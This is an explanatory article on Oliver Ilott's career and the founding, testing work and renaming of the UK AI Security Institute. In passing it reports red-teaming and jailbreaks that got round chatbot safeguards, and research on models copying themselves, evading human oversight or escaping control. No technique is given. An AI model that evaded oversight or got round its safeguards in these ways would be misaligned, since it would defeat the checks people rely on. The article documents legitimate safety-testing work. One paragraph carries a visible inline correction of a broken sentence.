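# Oliver Ilott and the civil service leadership of the UK's AI Security Institute

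## Ilott's career before 2023 and the post of director

Oliver Ilott, known as Ollie, is a British civil servant and the founding director of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tests the most capable AI models, in some cases before their release, and advises ministers on the risks. It began as a small team called the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. Ilott was its director from 2023 until August 2025, when he became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In August 2026 he was appointed to lead the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This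 separate body, created in July 2026, directs the government's AI strategy and its use of AI in public services.

AISI was an experiment in putting scientists whom AI companies compete to hire inside an ordinary government department. The director's post matters because those scientists needed someone to secure money, contracts and access to ministers for them. Oliver Ilott, who took the job, was a career official with a degree in English.

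### From a think tank to Downing Street

Ilott has a degree from Cambridge. According to his Institute for Government staff profile, *Oliver Ilott*, he worked for the shadow energy team in Parliament, in the House of Lords and in public sector PR, and was a senior researcher at the institute until June 2017. The institute is a London think tank that studies how Whitehall works, and much of what Ilott wrote there was about the machinery of government.

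*Making policy stick* (Ilott, Randall and colleagues, 2016) examined why governments lose interest in long-term problems, using four cases where they had stayed interested: British climate policy, British overseas aid, Ireland's anti-poverty strategy and the effort to reduce rough sleeping in England. New institutions feature heavily in the British cases. The Institute for Government credited the Rough Sleepers Unit, created in 1999, with cutting the number of people sleeping on the streets by two-thirds, and the Department for International Development with separating aid from foreign policy. Among Ilott's work, the Institute for Government also lists *Failing Well* (July 2016), on four organisations that recovered from serious failure. In shorter pieces, Ilott criticised the value-for-money assessment for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station and argued that the public had a right to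 know who sat on cabinet committees. The government published the membership after the Institute for Government made a Freedom of Information request.

He was also lead author of *Taking back control of trade policy*, a 2017 report on trade after Brexit. The report warned that the government could waste its limited capacity on too many negotiations at once, and recommended a strategy built around a few priority countries. It also called for civil servants who spend their careers developing deep knowledge of a subject, which it contrasted with Whitehall's normal habits. Ilott himself then had a generalist career, working on Brexit, the pandemic, the Prime Minister's domestic business and AI within about six years.

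According to DSIT's biography on GOV.UK, *Ollie Ilott*, Ilott worked on Brexit in the civil service from 2017 to 2020. He then led the strategy team of the COVID Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. After that he became deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister, leading the domestic affairs team in the No 10 private office.

A private office is the group of civil servants who work directly for a minister. They sort the minister's papers, arrange meetings, record decisions and pass instructions to the departments that carry them out. In Downing Street the principal private secretary heads the office. Ilott, as a deputy, led the part that dealt with domestic policy. Private secretaries can be closely involved in a single subject. For example, Oliver Jones, later a deputy director for international AI policy, worked on the 2023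 AI Safety Summit while a private secretary, according to the OECD's *Oliver Jones*. Private secretaries do not make policy in their own right, but they learn in detail what the prime minister wants and who in each department can get it done.

Some speaker biographies make his earlier roles sound more impressive. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*, he "ran the Prime Minister's private office", "set up" the COVID strategy team and was "a Brexit negotiator". According to GOV.UK, he led one team within the private office, "worked on Brexit" and led the COVID strategy team, but the page doesn't mention him setting it up. Both accounts of his Brexit work may be accurate, since the taskforce's chair wrote in 2023 that Ilott had led teams involved in the negotiations and in passing the legislation. The claim that he ran the private office is harder to reconcile with his title, which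 began with "deputy".

### The taskforce and its model

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Officials already in DSIT did some of the early work. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott* records that Cannicott, a deputy director who led the government's Office for AI, had a team working to set up the taskforce.

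In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test their newest models before release. The institute's testing would depend on this agreement, which Sunak obtained months before the taskforce announced a director.

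On 18 June the government named a chair from outside the civil service, Ian Hogarth. Hogarth had founded the concert company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual review of AI research and industry since 2018. In the press release, the UK government's placeholder

*Correction: the last sentence above broke off with a faulty source marker. The paragraph should read as follows, and the section continues from it.*

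On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, who came from outside the civil service, as chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said his team would be modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's COVID-19 vaccines. It would have the same "agility and delegated authority", so it could make decisions quickly without seeking approval for each one, and Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

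That autonomy had limits. In September, Hogarth's first progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" but added that it followed the same rules as everyone else. It was part of DSIT, and the department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, was the accounting officer, answerable to Parliament for the department's spending. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the taskforce, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied.

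### Ilott's appointment, and whether it was interim

The same progress report, dated 7 September 2023, announced Ilott as director but gave no start date. Hogarth wrote that Ilott had a reputation for recruiting and shaping teams, thanked the Prime Minister for releasing him, and praised his "'General Groves' energy". Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists at Los Alamos. Hogarth wanted a similar division of labour, with Ilott leading the civil service team that made the research possible.

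Two months later, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that Hogarth would remain chair and that a process for appointing a chief executive would begin shortly. It did not mention Ilott, so readers at the time could reasonably have thought his role was temporary.

Later accounts do not describe him as an interim director. DSIT's biography calls him a founding director, and Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, calls him the institute's former director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* uses "interim" for his successor, Adam Beaumont, and for Ilott's next job at DSIT, but not for his time at the institute. As of late 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* still lists a director among its leaders, and no chief executive. Most likely, Ilott was simply the director for about two years, though he may have held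 the post provisionally during the search for a chief executive.

### Who was in charge of what

Hogarth had the taskforce's public role. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, he recalled being told to report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and to build a research team quickly. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that he remained a partner at Plural, sold his shares in Anthropic and other AI companies, and agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in. Munby (2023), then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the Lords committee that she had reviewed his interests herself.

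Other people led the institute's scientific work. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, was the first research director. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more that February: Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, who would lead work on AI's effects on society. Buckley (2024), in *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, reported that Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI, had become chief technology officer by May 2024. Leung held that post until the end of September 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and building its research programme. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* also credits de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, with setting up the institute.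 Ilott can accurately be called its founding director, but he was one of several founders.

Ilott's line manager is harder to identify than Hogarth's. A director is two grades below the permanent secretary. The grade between them is director general, who usually runs several directorates. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), a job advert, places the institute in the department's Science, Innovation and Growth group. Another advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, places it in a director general's group for AI and emerging technology. Ilott would therefore normally have reported to a director general, who reported to the permanent secretary. Hogarth had a separate line to the Prime Minister. Ilott had just come from the Prime Minister's private office, so he was well placed to work with both.

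The clearest description of the director's duties is the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a 2026 advert for the post from after Ilott's time. It describes a director who leads on policy, national security and operations, advises ministers, and deals with AI companies and foreign governments. The director runs the organisation of about 200 people jointly with a chief research officer of equal standing, who leads on the science. Ilott worked with a chair, several research directors and a chief technology officer, so the advert is only a rough guide to his authority over the research.

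A director manages a budget that other people set. The November 2023 paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. By late 2026 the figure was £66 million a year. A director can choose priorities within the budget, but the permanent secretary answers for the spending and the Treasury's controls apply.

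The Civil Service Commission regulates fair and open competition for civil service jobs. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute worked with the commission on a process for recruiting AI specialists. Ilott could build a team quickly, but he could not appoint whomever he liked.

The director advises ministers, who decide policy. The institute has no regulatory powers, and the 2023 paper ruled out any responsibility for decisions to release a model. If the institute's researchers found something alarming in a model, Ilott could tell ministers and the company, but he could not order the company to withhold it.

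## Recruiting researchers and preparing the Bletchley summit

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, when Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair that June. The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, recruited by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan. He had put his PhD on hold in April to join the department. With so few specialists, the government could not test models itself and would have to trust the companies' own tests.

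In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen steeply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The taskforce accepted that it could not match the pay and said it would "compete on mission" instead, as the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. It also tried to give researchers the computing power they would have had in a company. The data science team at No 10 helped with this at first, and the taskforce supported plans for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

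### Borrowed expertise, then staff

At first, the taskforce relied partly on people who kept their careers elsewhere. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined on temporary secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

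An advisory board gave the taskforce access to senior people who would not have taken a job there. Its first seven members included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three others came from national security: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce wanted both groups because AI researchers generally don't know the secret details of biological or cyber threats, and security officials generally don't know how the models work.

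Outside organisations supplied expertise that the taskforce did not yet have on staff. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, led the work at the security firm Trail of Bits. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, including Gryphon Scientific and Apollo Research, which studies whether models might deceive their developers. These partnerships let the taskforce start work within weeks, though much of the expertise stayed outside government.

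Meanwhile, the taskforce was hiring its own staff. Its early recruits had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two AI safety centres. Jade Leung joined in the autumn. In February 2024, Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit had told him and Rajkumar the previous July that they might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving was now joining the institute, which had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

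Some early helpers soon left. Krueger went back to academia after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms whom the taskforce had announced in October, agreed with the institute to find other ways to work together. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Irving and Gal as former members of its leadership.

### Counting years of experience

The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its research team's years of frontier AI experience. The total started at three years, all Rajkumar's, and passed 50 after 11 weeks. It reached 150 by the end of October 2023 and stood at 168 in January 2024.

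These figures are good evidence that the taskforce solved its first problem. The department had one specialist in June and a working research team by the autumn, even though it could not compete on salary. If the 168 years of experience belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged about seven years each, so the institute was not simply hiring new graduates.

The total is a much weaker measure of what the team could do. Five people with ten years each and 25 people with two years each both add up to 50, but would make very different teams. None of the three reports defines "frontier AI experience" or explains whether a professor who works part-time counts in full. The total also leaves out knowledge of biology, cyber security and government, all of which the institute needed for its tests. And it can grow without any hiring, because 23 researchers who stay in their jobs together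 add almost two years every month. This may account for some of the increase from 150 to 168.

The reports also give little basis for crediting Ilott with the team's growth. The team already had its first 50 years of experience by 7 September, when Hogarth announced Ilott as director, and Hogarth said that he and Rajkumar had done the early hiring. The first report's praise for Ilott was based on his earlier jobs. The second and third reports do not mention him, although the team tripled in size, by its own measure, in the seven weeks after his appointment became public.

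### Exceptions to open competition

Civil service recruitment is slow partly because section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to appoint people on merit, after a fair and open competition. According to the Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment*, this is meant to find the best person for each job and remove bias from the choice.

Section 12 of the same Act lets the Civil Service Commission include exceptions in its recruitment rules. The Commission must be satisfied either that the needs of the civil service justify an exception or that the civil service needs it to take part in a government employment scheme. The institute's case relied on the first ground.

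The Commission has created ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can approve many of the junior appointments themselves, for up to two years. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) explains that departments need the Commission's agreement in advance for anyone at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, normally a director's grade, or anyone in a lower grade who earns as much. The second condition matters a great deal to the institute because it pays engineers as much as directors.

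In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission that its candidates were used to going from application to first day at work in about a week. Asking permission for each one would have made that impossible. Together they devised a pilot of "class approvals", which let a department get permission for a number of exceptional appointments of a certain type before it knows who the people will be. According to the Commission's description in January 2026, the institute could recruit a small number of people for specified types of role, but had to put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. As the Commission gained confidence in the process, it increased the number of exceptions the department could use, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

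The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed in this way, in entries dated between April and October 2025. They include a head of alignment, a head of testing, several engineers and a chief information security officer. All 15 have 24-month terms under the exception for temporary appointments.

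There is a strong case for the exceptions made for the institute's first researchers. Few people in government had the skills, the work was urgent, and a candidate with an offer from an AI company was unlikely to wait months for a civil service panel. The institute still advertises technical jobs publicly, and its normal process includes one or two skills tests and two to four interviews.

In the autumn of 2023 Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling their networks to join the taskforce. Word of mouth finds good people quickly in a small field, but it favours those who already know someone in it, a bias that open competition is meant to correct. The argument from urgency also weakens with time. By 2025 the institute could foresee that it would need a chief information security officer, and the rules for temporary appointments depend on whether the need is urgent or short-term,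 not on how rare the skills are.

The Commission's 2024 review criticised some departments for using the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. It covered only the appointments that departments approve themselves, so it did not assess the institute's class approvals. But the same question applies to 15 people who all have two-year terms.

The Commission is also judging a scheme that it helped to design. Its January 2026 account doesn't give figures for how many people the institute hired, how long hiring took, or how the recruits compared with those hired through open competition. The Commission refused only eight of the 461 ordinary requests it considered in 2024–25, so the main safeguards are the conditions attached to the class approvals and the publication of names.

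The Commission's account of the pilot quotes Jade Leung on behalf of the institute and does not mention Ilott. He was director when the pilot began, however, and his post involved work like getting a regulator to agree to something unusual. The class approvals came too late to explain the 2023 hiring.

### What the institute pays

An official advert from 2026, after Ilott had left, shows how the institute gets closer to the salaries that researchers can earn elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert, for a job studying AI's effects on society, offers between £105,000 and £115,000 at Level 5, the middle of five levels. The package has two parts:

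| Level 5 | Lowest offer | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £61,620 | £61,620 |
| Technical allowance | £43,380 | £53,380 |
| Total salary | £105,000 | £115,000 |

The engineer receives the allowance as ordinary pay and can spend it freely, but it does not count towards the employer's pension contribution. The institute contributes 28.97% of the base salary, about £17,850 a year. If it paid the same rate on the whole £105,000, the contribution would be about £30,400.

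The allowance also raises an engineer's pay to senior civil service levels. According to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026), the minimum salary was due to rise in 2026 to £86,000 for Pay Band 1, the grade of most deputy directors, and to £105,000 for Pay Band 2. A Level 5 engineer's base salary is far below both, but with the allowance, total pay starts at exactly the minimum for Pay Band 2, Ilott's old grade. This probably explains why the Commission's list of Pay Band 2 appointments includes engineers who don't manage a directorate.

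### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak had promised to host the first global summit on AI safety, and the government set it for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. For the first day, the new taskforce's researchers and partners prepared ten-minute demonstrations to show delegates evidence on misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress.

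Two representatives of the Prime Minister were mainly responsible for the diplomacy. The government announced their appointment on 10 August. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Jonathan Black was a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government who had been the UK's chief negotiator, or sherpa, for the G7 and G20, and a deputy national security adviser. Their job, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, was to bring together the leading AI countries, companies and experts and secure a shared approach to the risks.

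A week after the summit, Clifford explained some of the choices behind it to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The first day was for all attending countries, including China. On the second, Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, while Sunak chaired a separate one on safety testing with companies and "like-minded" countries. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to leave China out of Sunak's meeting, because testing involved close security cooperation and Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

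The two jobs overlapped in places. Clifford was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, and the taskforce and DSIT's summit team together held talks with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level before the event. Other officials dealt with the site. FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* describes more than ten temporary structures at Bletchley Park and a football stadium in Milton Keynes that served as the accreditation and security centre.

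Clifford counted four main results. All 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report on the subject, which Bengio would chair. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, and two more summits would follow. Clifford said that in the summer he would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

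It is uncertain how much the taskforce's demonstrations contributed to the testing agreement and to Sunak's decision to make the taskforce permanent. Hogarth later credited both to the effort to ground the summit in evidence, which included the demonstrations. He was well placed to know, but he was describing his own team's success. Several companies had promised the UK access to their models months before the agreement, and Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October, before any delegate had seen a demonstration.

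Hogarth does not attribute any part of the summit to Ilott in his three reports. Emran Mian, a DSIT director general one grade above Ilott, was the official who appeared before MPs with Clifford. As director, Ilott must have spent much of his first two months on the summit preparations, but no source describes a decision he made about them.

### From taskforce to institute

The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The taskforce's research team became the institute's core, and the advisory board stayed on. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. Both jobs remained with policy teams elsewhere in DSIT, which left the institute free to concentrate on safety.

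In its launch paper, DSIT said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and gave it three functions. The first was to evaluate advanced AI systems. The institute would look for abilities that could help criminals or hostile states, test how well safeguards worked, and study effects on society and the risk of losing control of AI. DSIT said these tests could not prove a system safe, but hoped they would give early warning of the worst dangers.

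The second function was basic research on AI safety, partly because DSIT expected the tests to have limits. DSIT wanted the institute to study problems such as how evaluators can underestimate what a model can do. It also wanted research on safer ways of building AI, especially where companies and universities were doing too little.

The third was to help information move between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI companies can tell one another, and DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between. Companies would share information voluntarily. The institute would also provide the staff for Bengio's scientific report, which the countries at Bletchley wanted in time for the next summit, in South Korea.

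## Testing companies' models, and Ilott's account of the institute's purpose

In November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, Ilott and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, published *Our First Year*. It was Ilott's most detailed public account of the institute's purpose, though it isn't clear which ideas were his. *Our First Year* argued that researchers should deal with disputed risks by measuring them. If people fear that a model could help with cyber attacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations, researchers should test for it, and repeat the tests as models improve.

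DSIT had already argued in 2023 that a government should test companies' models itself, because the companies' own safety research followed no common standard and tests related to national security need secret knowledge that companies do not have.

Like DSIT in its launch paper, Ilott and Leung made a limited claim for the results. The tests would help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene", but they were not "government safety certificates", and the institute would never endorse a model as safe. Companies remained responsible for what they built. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained to TIME that evaluation methods were too weak to rule out every risk. If testers ask a model for dangerous help in 500 different ways and it refuses every time, somebody else may still find another way that works.

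Some risks are also harder to measure than Ilott and Leung's argument suggests. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving explained that AI companies broadly agree on how people might misuse a model to make biological weapons. They have built safeguards against this, which the institute can try to break. There is much less agreement on whether or how AI systems could escape human control. When the institute began studying defences against that, no company had any, so the institute's researchers had to simulate defences before attacking them. Results from simulated defences depend on the researchers' assumptions, so they are less likely to settle an argument.

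### Three kinds of test

The institute's tests covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act on their own, the strength of their safeguards, and their effects on society. Ilott and Leung wrote that no single test was enough and described three methods the institute combined.

Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model, giving a quick measure of its abilities that is easy to repeat on the next model. But a high score can mislead because a developer can train a model on the test questions, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, pointed out in *Safety first?* (2024).

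In red-teaming, specialists in one threat work through a scenario with the model and change their approach as it responds. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Red-teaming can uncover weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the result depends on the experts' skill and how much time they have.

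In human uplift studies, researchers recruit people such as novices or computer science undergraduates and test whether AI makes them better at a potentially harmful task. Ilott and Leung compared these studies to randomised controlled trials.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and ask them to plan a harmless experiment that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. They give 100 people, chosen at random, an AI model and the internet, and the other 100 only the internet. If 35 people succeed with the model and 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Choosing at random makes it unlikely that the people with the model were more able to begin with. Because everyone has the internet, the difference reflects what the model adds to an ordinary search.

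Even with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the true effect could be small or large. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would include zero. Uplift studies therefore need many volunteers and a lot of time, which makes them hard to complete before a model's release. But they come closest to showing whether a model would make an attacker more likely to succeed, which is what a government needs to know.

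### What the tests found

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run the month before on publicly available models. Hogarth reported in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that even basic "jailbreaks" could get round the models' safeguards. He also said that in some areas the models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses, but that they struggled in others.

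By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models. It tested a version of Anthropic's Claude jointly with the US government. According to TIME, this version was better than any other model the testers had tried at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. The testers could also routinely get round its safeguards.

In December 2025, four months after Ilott left, the institute published trends from two years of testing, most of it done while he was director. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. They were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done, the kind of effect uplift studies measure. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling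 about every eight months.

### How the institute got access

The promise Sunak had obtained from the companies in May 2023 was vague. When he announced it that June as "early or priority access", officials in Downing Street were still working out what that meant, according to TIME. The companies might transfer their models to secure government computers, or just provide a link to models running on the companies' own computers.

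The government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Researchers need the weights to examine how a model works inside, which they cannot do by chatting with it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They also decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them for deeper access.

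The tests ran on the companies' computers, so if employees could watch, a company might alter its model to hide dangerous behaviour and pass. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information and used harmless substitutes instead. Irving's example was that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. TIME does not describe any way for the institute to check that the companies kept to the agreement.

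Ilott's part in these negotiations is unknown. The dispute over weights began in the weeks after Sunak's announcement, before the taskforce named Ilott as director. TIME mentions him only as co-author of *Our First Year*.

The institute tested at least three of the 16 models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Up to 13 were already public when the institute tested them, so the results could not affect their launch. Two people who knew about the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had revealed no significant new risks.

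### Agreements with other countries

Ilott and Leung wanted governments to agree in advance on which harms concerned them and how to detect those harms, so that they could respond quickly if the risks grew. Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report would give them a shared understanding of the evidence. Governments would then set "red lines" for what models should not be able to do, and track how close new models came to crossing them.

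The first attempt to set red lines came in May 2024, at the second AI summit, which the UK co-hosted in Seoul. There, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities "without appropriate mitigations". Their examples were help with chemical and biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. The agreement allowed a company to build such a model if it had suitable safeguards. It did not define what level of capability was unacceptable, and the institute was still working on thresholds the following January.

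Also at Seoul, 16 AI companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Ilott and Leung counted these commitments among the institute's achievements, although the British and South Korean governments announced them jointly. Irving recalled that in his first days at the institute he helped with the wording to make sure the technical details were right.

The institute's closest partner was its American counterpart. In April 2024 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed an agreement for the two institutes to collaborate on testing, standards and research. A partnership with Canada followed in May, when the UK institute also announced an office in San Francisco. In November, institutes from ten founding members held the first meeting of an international network. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center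 for European Policy Analysis, lists the members as the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

The American agreement mattered because the UK has little legal authority over companies based in the US. The US institute had about a tenth of the UK institute's budget, but in August 2024 it signed its own agreements for pre-release access with OpenAI and Anthropic. Working closely with the US also made the UK's plans more vulnerable to American politics. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) reported that the US did not take part in the network's second and third joint tests, which the UK helped to lead.

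### Did the tests influence companies?

The main criticism of the institute was that companies could ignore it. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the institute the pre-release access it had asked for. The same month, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies, but he mentioned only one model the institute had tested before release, probably Gemini Ultra, because o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out later that year. Both accounts could therefore be true. Access improved over the following months.

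The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that access would not be enough. A company can change a model after the tests, and the safety of a product depends on who uses it and how. It compared the system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and regulators cannot refuse approval. It wanted the AI Security Institute to have legal powers to demand models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. Ilott and Leung refused to certify models and never claimed that a good result proved a product safe, which partly answers the criticism of the tests but not the criticism about powers.

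MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that Ilott told a standards summit in 2025 that companies submitted their models because they wanted to know about problems, and that the institute could not compel them to do so. The summit was probably the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), in London that March. Ilott also warned that the speed of AI development would make it difficult to devise standards, because developers were already looking ahead to potentially riskier models.

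There is good evidence that companies value the help. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI released the model in 2025 only after all of the weaknesses were fixed. But a company has less reason to cooperate when fixing a problem would delay a launch or require giving up a valuable feature. Neither TIME nor CEPA describes a company postponing or cancelling a release because of the institute's tests.

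The institute's influence is also difficult to judge because it often published neither its results nor what companies did about them. Ilott and Leung explained that the results often contained sensitive material, and the institute cited intellectual property as well. Those are good reasons not to publish how testers got a model to help with a weapon, but weaker reasons not to say whether the company fixed the problem. Because the system was voluntary, the institute needed companies' cooperation and had an interest in not embarrassing them. Irving told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with them.

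In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. Companies could use it without sharing any secrets. By November, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers had adopted it.

Irving's 2026 account, which he wrote as he prepared to leave, is mainly about the institute's influence on governments. He wrote that he had seen many cases of its technical work informing important policy choices, often behind the scenes. One of his public examples was the institute's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) supports his account, quoting Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Readers cannot check the private examples, and Irving was also using the post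 to recruit his successor.

The AI Security Institute's influence over ministers does not give it power over companies. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but found that it still depended on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action.

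### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". In the same release, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes including child sexual abuse. Hogarth supported the change and said the institute had focused on security from the start. The release does not quote Ilott.

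Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". He also wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle added that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation, that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias, and that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

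Kyle exaggerated the continuity. Three months earlier, Ilott and Leung had listed effects on society among the institute's main areas of testing. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on subjects such as AI reinforcing bias in transport and emergency services.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted that safety means preventing harm in general, including from faulty technology, while security usually implies an attacker. A body concerned only with security might therefore overlook accidents.

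Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce in 2023, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that superficial checks could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She also said that evaluators needed insulation from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government had also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, which made it a potential customer of a company whose models it tested.

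Some people thought the government had not moved far enough from its concern with risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti suggested an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

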